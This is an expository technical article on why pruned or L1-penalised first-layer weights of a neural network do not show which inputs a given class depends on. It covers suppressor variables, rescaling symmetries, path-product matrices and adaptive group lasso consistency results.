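# Reading input relevance from a neural network's first-layer weights, and why pruned weights do not show which inputs a class depends on

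## First-layer weights, pruning, and what it means for a class to depend on an input

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, its inputs, into another list, its outputs, through successive layers of weighted sums. In a classifier, each output is a score for one class. For example, a clinic's network might take a patient's temperature, blood pressure and age, and return one score for influenza and another for pneumonia. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of known cases. Afterwards, people usually want to know which inputs matter, and the easiest place to look is the weights that multiply the inputs directly. Practitioners often add a penalty during training that pushes many of these weights to zero, then treat the inputs that still have nonzero weights as the relevant ones.

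### The network and its first-layer matrix

One hidden layer is enough to state the problem. Between the inputs and the outputs sit m hidden neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through a nonlinear function. With d inputs, x1 to xd, hidden neuron h computes

z(h) = ReLU( b(h) + W1(h,1)·x1 + … + W1(h,d)·xd )

Here b(h) is a constant called the bias, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The score for class k is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons:

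o(k) = c(k) + W2(k,1)·z(1) + … + W2(k,m)·z(m)

The network predicts the class with the highest score. The first-layer weights W1(h, j) form a matrix, W1, with one row per hidden neuron h and one column per input j. The output weights are W2(k, h). A deeper network has more layers between the hidden neurons and the scores, but its inputs still enter only through W1.

People read relevance from W1 because input xj can affect the scores only through column j of W1, whose entries multiply it in the hidden neurons' sums. If the whole column is zero, xj drops out of every sum, so changing it changes neither the hidden neurons' values nor the scores, whatever the output weights are.

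The reverse inference is weaker because a nonzero entry in column j shows only that xj reaches some hidden neuron, and that neuron's output weights may all be zero. In that case, the neuron's incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output (Dinh and Ho, 2020, *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*).

### How the zeros get there

Ordinary training almost never produces a weight of exactly zero, but training with an L1 penalty can. The penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the data alone would set a single weight to a, and the loss grows as half the squared distance from a. The penalty moves the best value λ closer to zero, or to exactly zero if a is within λ of zero. For λ = 0.5, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 goes to 0. A penalty of λ/2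 times the squared weight would only shrink the 0.3 to 0.2, because its pull toward zero weakens as the weight shrinks, while the L1 penalty's pull stays constant.

Gradient-based training tends to leave such weights near zero, so a pruning step often follows. Pruning sets weights to zero because they are small or judged unimportant. Magnitude pruning goes by size alone, either removing every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold or keeping only a fixed number of the largest. That number can be very small. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) compares its method with an earlier design, the ψ network, for which it used an L1 penalty (λ = 0.0001) on all layers and a cap of three or four nonzero incoming weights, depending on the dataset.

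Neither the L1 penalty nor magnitude pruning specifically removes whole columns. A network with 4 inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 80 first-layer weights. If three quarters of them are pruned, the remaining 20 could be spread five to a column, and the matrix would look sparse even though every input was still connected. Dinh and Ho likewise object that an input drops out only when all its connections reach zero together, which the plain L1 penalty does not actively encourage. The usual remedy is group lasso, which penalises the norm of all the weights leaving an input so that they reach zero as a block.

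### Scoring a column

Most columns of a pruned matrix are neither empty nor full, so people condense each into one number. One common choice is the sum of the absolute weights in the column, which Barbiero and colleagues adopt as a first approximation to relevance (in a network that has separate first-layer weights for each class). Another is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, from which Dinh and Ho build their penalty. Both scores are zero exactly when the column is all zeros. They can disagree about everything else, as an invented matrix with four hidden neurons shows:

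| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Hidden neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden neuron 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Euclidean norm | 3 | 2 | 0 |

By the sum, x2 ranks first. By the Euclidean norm, which favours a few large weights over many moderate ones, x1 does.

Column scores are comparable only if the inputs are on a common scale. If a clinic switches from recording height in metres to centimetres, every height value becomes 100 times larger, and a network whose height weights are 100 times smaller computes exactly the same outputs. The column score for height falls by a factor of 100 even though the network's behaviour has not changed. The L1 penalty also favours an input with large values over an equally useful one with small values, because the first needs only small weights, which add little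 to the penalty.

The remedy is to rescale the inputs before training, for instance to the range from 0 to 1. Barbiero and colleagues do this to treat inputs as logical statements that are more or less true, but it also makes the columns comparable. Inputs with the same range can still differ in how much they vary. A yes/no input that equals 1 for one patient in a thousand has the same range as one that equals 1 for half of them. Equal weights on the two would give equal column scores, even though the rare input changes the result for almost nobody.

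### Two senses of dependence

When someone asks whether influenza "depends on" temperature in such a network, the question may be about the network or about the patients.

A network's class output functionally depends on an input if changing that input alone can change the output. Dinh and Ho define the opposite case, calling an input non-significant if replacing its value with any other, at any point of the input domain, leaves the network's output unchanged. One point where the class output changes is therefore enough to establish dependence, even if no real patient would have that combination of values.

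An input is statistically associated with a class if knowing the input's value changes the probability of the class. This association is a property of the data and can be defined without reference to a network.

An input can be associated with a class even if the network's output does not functionally depend on it. For example, if the clinic's network receives the patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two columns of data are identical. The L1 penalty is then the same whether the network puts all the weight on one copy or splits it between them, and training may well end with the Fahrenheit column of W1 at zero. In that case the network's output does not depend on the Fahrenheit input, but temperature in Fahrenheit is still associated with influenza.

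### Suppressor variables

The opposite case, functional dependence without association, is more surprising. The standard example comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on many measurement channels and then read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two channels. The first records a signal of interest s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

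x1 = s + d, x2 = d

Let s be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The difference x1 − x2 equals s, so a classifier with weights 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. x2 contains only heartbeat, and a classifier given x2 alone could do no better than chance. Judging the channels by the size of their weights would still make them equally important.

A ReLU network can also compute x1 − x2 as the difference between two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). The rows of its first-layer matrix are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In both columns, the absolute values sum to 2 and the Euclidean norm is about 1.41, so neither score shows which channel carries the signal.

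The input x2 becomes informative about the signal once x1 is known. For example, if x1 is 4, the signal must be +1 when x2 is 3 and −1 when x2 is 5. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable because a model can use it to suppress noise in another input.

Suppressors also occur outside brain scans. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simplified model, the reading rises by 40 units if the patient has diabetes and by 0.4 units for every unit of carbohydrate eaten. The amount of carbohydrate eaten is independent of whether the patient has diabetes, but a good classifier will still give it a negative weight to subtract breakfast's effect from the reading. Someone who read that weight as a medical finding would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

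The weight on a suppressor can also exceed the weight on the informative input. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues draw two classes from normal distributions whose means differ in x1 but not in x2, with correlated noise in the two channels. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x1, 0.04 for x2, and 0.92 for the best linear combination of the two, which gives x2 twice the weight of x1. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show that, in general for this kind of problem, the weight on x2 divided by the weight on x1 is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation of the noise between the channels and s1 and s2 are its standard deviations in each. This ratio depends only on the noise, not on the class. If the noise in x2 is small and closely correlated with the noise in x1, x2 gets a very large weight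 relative to x1.

Pruning does not solve this problem, because the classifier is much less accurate without the suppressor, x2. In the two-neuron network above, suppose the disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Setting the x2 column to zero leaves the network with only x1, and its accuracy falls from 100% to about 63%. An L1 penalty mild enough to preserve accuracy will therefore not set that column to zero.

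Haufe and colleagues tested the L1 penalty on simulated recordings from 64 channels, one corner of which carried a distractor and no signal. They compared each set of classifier weights with the true strength of the signal in every channel. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the L1 penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights, and all three sets of weights were large in the distractor's corner. They conclude that regularisation cannot make such weights more interpretable. Their correlations suggest that it helps somewhat, although it did not remove the suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the narrower claim, which I think is correct, that sparsity alone does not rule out that an input with a nonzero weight is a suppressor.

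Haufe and colleagues measure association rather than dependence by replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is s, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. This correction needs the data as well as the weights, because if the inputs were independent, the same weights of 1 and −1 would mean that both inputs carry information about the class.

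The result of a test also depends on whether one changes the network's input or the patient's heartbeat. Raising x2 while holding x1 fixed changes the score, so the score functionally depends on x2. Speeding up the heartbeat moves x1 and x2 together, so the score stays the same. Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that phrases such as "using a feature" have a clear meaning. The meaning is clear enough for functional dependence, provided one specifies that the change is to the network's input and not to what the input measures.

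An input can be relevant to a class without being associated with it by itself. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let the class be "yes" exactly when they differ (the exclusive or, XOR). Knowing either input alone leaves the probability of "yes" at one half, but knowing both determines the class. Haufe and colleagues treat association between the single input and the class as a necessary condition for most purposes that relevance scores serve, but this condition is too strict when inputs matter jointly. Martin and Haufe make this objection to measures that consider one input at a time, although their printed example, the product of two such coin flips, does not support it. If x1 is 0, the product must be 0, so x1 is informative by itself.

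Joint effects and suppression can occur in the same problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which the class is the sign of the product of two independent signals, s1 and s2. The inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where d is a disturbance. None of the inputs is associated with the class by itself, so testing them one at a time would reject all three, including the two that carry the signals. The best classifier takes the sign of (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which depends on all three inputs, so a test of functional dependence would accept all three, including x3, which contains only the disturbance.

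### The question for a pruned matrix

Weights alone can give information only about functional dependence. If an input's column in W1 is all zeros, the network as a whole does not depend on that input. But users of a classifier usually want to know about a particular class. A doctor may want to know whether the pneumonia score depends on age, and W1 has a column for age but no row for pneumonia. In 2021, Barbiero and colleagues trained a small network with four inputs and four classes, and its L1-pruned first layer did not make evident which inputs mattered for which class. Because the network was small and the pruning imperfect, this result leaves open whether W1 would show which inputs a given class depends on if training had removed every first-layer weight the network can do without.

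## Theory: why the first-layer matrix cannot say which class uses which input

Training could remove every first-layer weight that a network can do without, and W1 would still not show which inputs a given class depends on. A network small enough to build by hand proves this. It solves the four-input problem that Barbiero and colleagues used, in which every input is 0 or 1. Class y is the XOR of x1 and x2. Class z is the OR of x3 and x4, so z is 1 when at least one of them is 1. The other two classes, not-y and not-z, are the complements, and every case belongs to one class from each pair. Four hidden neurons are enough:

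h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 + x4), h4 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

The outputs are weighted sums of these (z now stands for a class, and h1 to h4 for the hidden neurons' values):

y = h1 + h2, not-y = 1 − h1 − h2

z = h3 − h4, not-z = 1 − h3 + h4

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0, so y is 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1 and the other is 0, so y is 1. For z, when x3 + x4 is 0, 1 or 2, h3 is 0, 1 or 2 and h4 is 0, 0 or 1, respectively, so h3 − h4 is 0, 1 or 1.

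The first-layer matrix is:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Half of the sixteen entries are zero. If the rest of the network stays the same, setting any one of the other eight to zero would make some output miss its target of 0 or 1 for at least one combination of inputs. Yet every column has a sum of 2 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.41, so neither score separates the inputs that matter to y from those that matter to z.

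### Swapping the outputs

If we exchange the output weights and constants of y and z, and likewise those of not-y and not-z, the output y becomes h3 − h4. It then depends on x3 and x4 instead of x1 and x2, although every first-layer weight and bias is unchanged.

Suppose a rule takes a first-layer matrix and returns the inputs on which y depends. It would have to return x1 and x2 for the original network, and x3 and x4 for the swapped network. The two networks have the same matrix, so the rule, however elaborate, gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. The argument also works at any depth, because we can swap the output weights of any two classes that depend on different inputs.

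Any output computed from these four hidden neurons depends either on both x1 and x2 or on neither, and the same holds for x3 and x4. W1 therefore does narrow the sixteen subsets of inputs that y could depend on to four (no inputs, the first pair, the second pair, or all four inputs). The output weights determine which of the four is correct. Someone who already knows the task can match the pairs to the classes by looking at W1, but only by relying on that knowledge.

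Researchers who use neural networks to find which time series influence others ran into the same problem. One series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other, and researchers commonly forecast all the series with a single network. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) observed in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* that shared hidden layers make it difficult to state conditions on the weights under which a series influences one output but not another. The swap shows that it is impossible to state such conditions using first-layer weights alone.

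Tank and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each series they wanted to predict, with a group lasso on its first layer. Each first-layer matrix then concerns only one output, so it needs no output index. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) adapts an L1-penalised classifier to several classes in the same way, with one small yes/no network per class. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024) keeps a single network but reads influence from the Jacobian rather than from the weights. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so it has a row for every output.

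### Weights that cancel

Even a network with one output can have a large column sum for an input that does not affect the output. We can add two neurons to the hand-built network that both compute ReLU(x3) and feed into y with weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel for every value of x3, so y is still the XOR of x1 and x2. But the column sum for x3 rises from 2 to 4, the highest in the matrix, so ranking inputs by column sum would put x3 first even though it has no effect on y.

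Tank and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they call a zero column a sufficient but not a necessary condition for an input to have no influence. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, though. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) studies which sets of weights give the same function, and many of its results concern "generic" weights, which exclude accidental cancellations. Generic weights are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given weights, so a tiny change can remove an exact cancellation.

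Near-cancellation doesn't require a coincidence of exact values, and it misleads a reader of W1 almost as badly as exact cancellation. If the −1 is changed to −0.99, y does depend on x3, but moving x3 from 0 to 1 changes y by only 0.01. The column sum for x3 is still 4.

A nonzero weight can also lead into a neuron that never switches on. If inputs run from 0 to 1, ReLU(x3 − 2) is always 0, so its incoming weight adds 1 to the column of x3 and nothing to any output. Deeper networks offer more ways to change weights without changing the output. Every ReLU network allows two such changes: reordering the neurons in a layer and rescaling them. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) looks for others in randomly initialised networks. Its experiments indicate that the probability that a network has no others falls towards 0 as depth increases and rises towards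 1 as width and the number of inputs increase. These estimates are for untrained networks, so they are only weak evidence about trained and pruned ones.

### Rescaling a hidden neuron

For any positive number c, ReLU(c·u) equals c·ReLU(u). Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof for a neuron in any layer.

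If c = 10 for h1, its row in W1 becomes (10, −10, 0, 0), and its output weights shrink to 0.1 for y and −0.1 for not-y. The network's outputs stay the same for every input. The absolute weights in the columns of x1 and x2 now sum to 11, while those of x3 and x4 still sum to 2. Rescaling h3 by 10 instead would have put x3 and x4 ahead.

Each hidden neuron has its own free scaling factor, so rescaling can change most of a ranking of inputs by column sums. If one input has the larger absolute weight in some neuron and another input has the larger absolute weight in a different neuron, either input can be put ahead by sufficiently scaling up the neuron where its weight is larger. Rescaling cannot reverse the order of two inputs only when the same input has at least as large an absolute weight in every neuron.

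Magnitude pruning has the same weakness. Suppose a pruning rule keeps only the four largest first-layer weights. The rule sets the columns of x3 and x4 to zero if h1 and h2 have the factor of 10, and the columns of x1 and x2 if h3 and h4 have it. The two networks computed the same function before pruning, but reading their pruned matrices would lead to opposite conclusions about which inputs matter.

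*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes this objection to pruning whole neurons by how much their values vary. Multiplying a neuron's value by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so rescaling each neuron by its own factor can produce any ranking of the neurons whose values vary. The variance times the sum of the squared outgoing weights does not change, because that sum falls by a factor of 100. A score computed from W1 alone does not include the outgoing weights, so it cannot correct for rescaling in this way.

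Further training does not simply undo a rescaling. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling changes how fast a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. In the example, the weights into h1 are ten times larger, and their gradients are ten times smaller because the signal reaches them through output weights of 0.1. Relative to their size, one step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the incoming weights a hundredth as much as it would have before the rescaling, and the output weights a hundred times as much. Two networks that start as the same function can thus end up with different functions and different first-layer matrices.

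In networks with one hidden layer, rescaling and reordering the hidden units are usually the only weight changes that preserve the function. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that no others do for a dense set of weights. The interesting exceptions come from the identity ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, and the OR half of the hand-built network is one of them.

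With inputs that are never negative, h3 is simply x3 + x4. Gegenfurtner and colleagues call such a neuron linear, since its ReLU never has anything to cut off. Put u = x3 + x4 − 1 into the identity, and h4 becomes x3 + x4 − 1 + ReLU(1 − x3 − x4). Subtracting this from h3 gives

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x3 − x4)

A single neuron now replaces h3 and h4. The columns of x3 and x4 sum to 1 instead of 2, but z is unchanged for every non-negative input. The swap also works on this smaller network.

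### A single softmax layer

A classifier without hidden neurons has a weight matrix with one row per class, so it might seem to avoid these problems. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Suppose there are two inputs and two classes, with weights (2, 3) for class 1 and (0, 3) for class 2. Then

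P(class 1) = exp(2·x1 + 3·x2) / [exp(2·x1 + 3·x2) + exp(3·x2)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−2·x1)]

x2 has dropped out. If x1 is 1, class 1 has a probability of about 0.88 whatever the value of x2. By column sums, x2 scores 6 and x1 scores 2. The rows are no better, since each class has its largest weight on the input that has no influence on its probability.

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between class scores. Adding the same number to an input's weight for every class changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In a network with hidden layers, the same is true of the weights from each neuron in the last hidden layer to the class scores.

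Softmax can also make a class's probability depend on an input that does not affect its score. In the clinic's network, a high temperature might raise the score for influenza without changing the score for pneumonia. The probability of pneumonia would still fall, because the two probabilities share a denominator. One therefore has to specify whether "pneumonia" means the score or the probability. In the rest of this section, it means the score unless the text mentions probabilities.

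### What an L1 penalty repairs

An L1 penalty on both layers removes the cancelling pair. The two extra neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, which add 4λ to the penalty. Setting all four weights to zero removes this 4λ without changing the outputs. A network that contains the pair is not even at a local optimum, since shrinking both outgoing weights by the same proportion lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. The best solution also excludes the near-cancelling pair. That pair's net contribution to y is 0.01·ReLU(x3), and it adds 3.99λ to the penalty. A single neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 0.1 makes the same contribution and adds only 0.2λ.

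The penalty also fixes the scale of every neuron. Let A be the sum of the absolute weights into a hidden neuron and B the sum of the absolute weights out of it, with no penalty on biases. Rescaling by c leaves the training loss alone and changes the neuron's share of the penalty to

λ·(c·A + B/c)

The derivative with respect to c is λ·(A − B/c²), which is zero when c = √(B/A). At that value, the incoming sum c·A and the outgoing sum B/c both equal √(A·B). So at an optimum, the weights into each neuron have the same absolute sum as the weights out of it. For the rescaled h1, A is 20 and B is 0.2, so the penalty is 20.2λ. The best factor is √(0.2/20) = 0.1, which restores the original weights. The incoming and outgoing sums are then both 2, and the penalty is 4λ. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) uses the same argument for a penalty on squared weights,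 where it equalises Euclidean norms instead of absolute sums.

This balance can be checked in a trained network by comparing the two sums for each neuron. A large mismatch means training stopped well short of an optimum. Even with the scale fixed, the size of the weights does not measure relevance to a class. Suppose the hand-built network had no output for not-y. The outgoing sum of h1 and h2 would fall from 2 to 1, the balance would move to √2, and the columns of x1 and x2 would shrink to about 1.41 while those of x3 and x4 stayed at 2. The network would still compute y exactly as before. At the optimum, the size of a neuron's row in W1 therefore reflects the total weight leaving the neuron, which is not enough to determine which classes receive it.

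Penalising only the first layer works much less well, because nothing stops the output weights from growing. Dividing W1 and the hidden biases by 1,000 and multiplying the output weights by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged but cuts the penalty to a thousandth of its value. Repeating this lowers the penalty further, so there is no optimum for any network that needs its inputs. Training takes a limited number of steps and rescales the weights this way only partly, to an extent that depends on the starting weights and the learning rate.

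Large weights in later layers can compensate for small ones in W1, but there are several ways to limit this. *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification* (2017) adds a penalty on the squared weights of the later layers. *Validation-Free Sparse Learning* (2024) normalises the later layers. Dinh and Ho assume in their theory that no weight exceeds a fixed bound.

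With softmax outputs, the L1 penalty solves only part of the problem. Subtracting a number t from both classes' weights on x2 makes their penalty λ·(|3 − t| + |3 − t|), which is smallest at t = 3, where both weights are correctly zero. For x1 the penalty is λ·(|2 − t| + |0 − t|), which equals 2λ for every t from 0 to 2. The weights on x1 could be 2 and 0, 1 and −1, or 0 and −2, with the same probabilities and the same penalty. The pair (2, 0) looks as if only class 1 used x1, and (0, −2) looks as if only class 2 did, but both probabilities depend on x1 in every case because they add up to 1. A penalty on squared weights would at least be smallest at 1 and −1.

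Adding a penalty does not make W1 show which class uses which input. Suppose we exchange the names of y and z, and of their complements, in the training data. If the loss and the penalty treat all classes alike, the swapped network does exactly as well on the renamed data as the original did on the original data, with the same total penalty. So if one network is optimal for its data, the other is too, and both have the same W1. A stronger penalty, a group lasso or a better optimiser does not change this. Theorems on when training recovers the relevant inputs, such as Dinh and Ho's, concern inputs relevant to the network's output as a whole. Finding which inputs one class uses requires either giving each class its own first-layer weights or reading the later weights as well.

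### Following paths from an input to a class

Reading the later weights as well allows one valid inference, that class k does not depend on input j if every path from j to k is inactive. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019) defines a path as a sequence of weights that leads from an input, through one neuron in each hidden layer, to an output. A path is inactive if at least one of its weights is zero. With one hidden layer, the inference holds because each hidden neuron has either zero weight from input j or zero weight to class k, so changing input j does not change the output for class k.

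To check all pairs at once, Lachapelle and colleagues replace every weight by its absolute value and multiply the matrices. For one hidden layer this gives C = |W2|·|W1|, whose entry for class k and input j is the sum, over all paths between them, of the products of the absolute weights. For the hand-built network it is:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| not-y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
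| z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| not-z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Unlike W1, this matrix has an index for the class, and its entries are zero wherever no path connects the input to the class. Swapping the outputs swaps its rows. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the matrix unchanged, because the two factors cancel along every path through the neuron. *Path-SGD* (2015) links path products to ordinary weight penalties, whose values do change under rescaling. The lowest value that a per-neuron norm penalty can take among all rescaled copies of a network is a norm of the path products.

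Because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values, the entries of C also limit how large an effect can be. Changing xj by some amount changes the score of class k by at most C(k, j) times that amount. This limit is useful for the near-zero weights that training leaves behind. Lachapelle and colleagues, who train one network per variable to recover a causal graph, permanently remove an input once its summed path products fall below 0.0001. If the input ranges from 0 to 1, removing it can change a score by at most 0.0001.

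A positive entry in C does not prove that the class depends on the input. The cancelling pair raises the entry for y and x3 from 0 to 2, but y still ignores x3. Connection-weight scores, which keep the signs when adding up the products, correctly give 0 for y and x3. But they also give 0 for every class and every input of the original hand-built network, because each real dependence there runs through one positive and one negative product of equal size. Softmax outputs add a further restriction, because a class's probability can depend on an input that has a path only to another class.

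Ordinary pruning also leaves many input-class pairs connected, and the rule does not apply to those. Suppose a network has 20 hidden neurons and pruning removes three quarters of the weights in both layers, independently at random. A given path then survives with probability 1/16, and the chance that all 20 paths between an input and a class are broken is (15/16)^20, or about 28%. The rule would not apply to the other 72% of pairs, even if the class did not depend on the input in many of them. *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021) proposes a penalty to address this problem. The penalty groups all the paths between one input and one output and pushes the products of their weights to zero together, so that training disconnects whole pairs instead of scattering zeros through the matrices.

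## Theory: when zeros in the first layer identify the relevant inputs

If a column of W1 is zero, the network ignores the corresponding input. The nonzero columns identify the relevant inputs only if training also sets the column of every input the network does not need to zero, which it provably does under certain conditions.

### Removing an input as a block

The L1 penalty acts on each weight separately, so a penalty strong enough to drop an irrelevant input may also drop a relevant one. This can happen even in the simple case again, where the loss grows as half the squared distance from the weights learned without the penalty. Suppose there are 20 hidden neurons, and without the penalty a relevant input would have a weight of 0.3 into each. Because of noise in the sample, an irrelevant input would have a weight of 0.1 into 19 neurons and 0.35 into the last one. Setting all of the irrelevant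 input's weights to zero requires a λ of at least 0.35, which also sets all 20 of the relevant input's weights to zero.

Group lasso avoids this. For a network f with one output, trained on n examples with inputs x_i and targets y_i, it minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ Σ_j ‖W1(·, j)‖

where ‖W1(·, j)‖ is the Euclidean norm of column j. In the simple case, this penalty shortens every column by λ and empties any column whose norm is λ or less. The relevant column above has a norm of 1.34 and the irrelevant one a norm of 0.56, so any λ between those values drops only the irrelevant input. Many small weights that agree now count as evidence for an input, whereas the L1 penalty discards them one by one.

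The columns that a group lasso keeps are usually dense, because the penalty does not push individual weights within a column to zero. Feng and Simon's sparse-input networks (2017) therefore combine the group lasso with a lasso on individual first-layer weights, so that training can drop whole inputs and remove some connections from the inputs it keeps. As Dinh and Ho describe it, the theory for these networks covers prediction and the convergence of importance scores rather than exact selection. It also implicitly assumes that the trained network is the same size as the smallest network that could have generated the data.

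Group lasso applies the same λ to every column, and a λ strong enough to empty the irrelevant columns can shrink the relevant ones too much. Adaptive group lasso adjusts the strength to each column. It first fits the network with group lasso, which gives a first-layer matrix V, and then fits it again by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + ζ Σ_j ‖W1(·, j)‖ / ‖V(·, j)‖^γ

Here ζ is the new penalty strength and γ is a positive exponent, which Dinh and Ho set to 2 in their experiments. With λ = 0.3 in the example, the initial fit gives the relevant column a norm of 1.04 and the irrelevant one a norm of 0.26. With γ = 2, the refit then penalises the irrelevant column about 16 times as strongly.

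### The consistency theorem

Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, first analysed this procedure for networks with one output and one hidden layer, using the smooth activation function tanh (hyperbolic tangent) instead of ReLU. They called an input non-significant if all its weights in the true network are zero. This is not always the same as the output not depending on the input, since nonzero weights can cancel. The two definitions agree here because Dinh and Ho assume that the true network has no idle neurons and no two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are identical up to sign. Any network of the same size that computes the same function then differs from the true one only in the order of its neurons and the signs of their weights and biases, so an input whose weights are all zero in one network has all-zero weights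 in the other. The assumption also rules out the cancelling pair in the previous section, whose two neurons have identical incoming weights.

Dinh and Ho's second paper of the same year, on deep networks, drops this assumption and defines significance as functional dependence. They prove that the two-step procedure is consistent under this definition. For any probability below 1, such as 99%, once the sample is large enough, there is at least that probability that every significant input has a nonzero column and every other input has a column of exact zeros. The initial λ must shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), and ζ must approach zero, but not too fast. The printed theorem omits the condition that ζ approaches zero, but the proof requires it.

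The proof begins with all networks that compute the true function. In each, the column of a significant input has at least some minimum norm, because otherwise the function could not depend on that input. Setting a non-significant input's column to zero leaves the function unchanged and lowers the penalty. The group lasso fit therefore approaches networks whose columns for non-significant inputs are zero. In the fit itself, these columns shrink as the data grow, at a rate that Dinh and Ho bound, but they need not reach zero.

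The refit makes the small columns for irrelevant inputs exactly zero. Suppose it left a nonzero column of norm r for an irrelevant input j. Setting that column to zero would raise the average error by at most M·r, for some constant M, and would lower the penalty by ζ·r/‖V(·, j)‖^γ. As ‖V(·, j)‖ falls towards zero, this reduction eventually exceeds M·r. The network with the nonzero column would then not minimize the error plus the penalty, so the refit could not have chosen it.

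Dinh and Ho know of no such result for group lasso alone. In their simulation with 5,000 examples, group lasso alone never selected exactly the right inputs, while the two-step procedure did so in 63 of 100 runs.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem needs analytic activation functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not because of its kink at zero. If two analytic networks give the same outputs throughout the region covered by the data, they give the same outputs everywhere. This isn't always true of ReLU networks. For example, the neuron ReLU(x3 − 2) matches the zero function for every x3 between 0 and 1 but is positive above 2. The proof therefore fails for ReLU networks, though the conclusion may still hold. Dinh and Ho say only that extending the theorem to them would take non-trivial effort.

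The inputs must also have a probability density that is positive and continuous over an open region. Inputs that are always 0 or 1 have no density, so the theorem does not cover the four-input problem, even with tanh neurons. This is probably a technicality if every combination of zeros and ones occurs in the data, because the outputs still determine which inputs matter and the main steps of the proof appear to carry over. Missing combinations are a more serious problem because they can leave no unique set of relevant inputs. For example, if a clinic records age as three yes/no inputs for young, middle-aged and old, exactly one of them is 1 for each patient, so any one can be computed from the other two.

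Perfectly correlated inputs, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, violate the density assumption in the same way, but strong, imperfect correlation is allowed. Analyses of the ordinary lasso often limit how strongly relevant and irrelevant inputs may correlate. Dinh and Ho don't need such limits because they use adaptive weights. Their theorem therefore applies even to two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, but telling them apart may take an enormous sample. The theorem doesn't give the required sample size, so a user cannot tell from it whether a dataset is large enough.

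Other assumptions concern the model and its training:

- A network of the same architecture as the trained one, plus random noise, must have generated the targets. The trained network may have more neurons than necessary.
- Every weight must stay within a fixed bound, which limits rescaling.
- The size of the network, including its number of inputs, must stay fixed as the data grow. Dinh and Ho name the search for cancer genes, where inputs far outnumber patients, as a case outside their theory.
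- The fit must be the global minimum of the objective, which gradient-based training does not guarantee.

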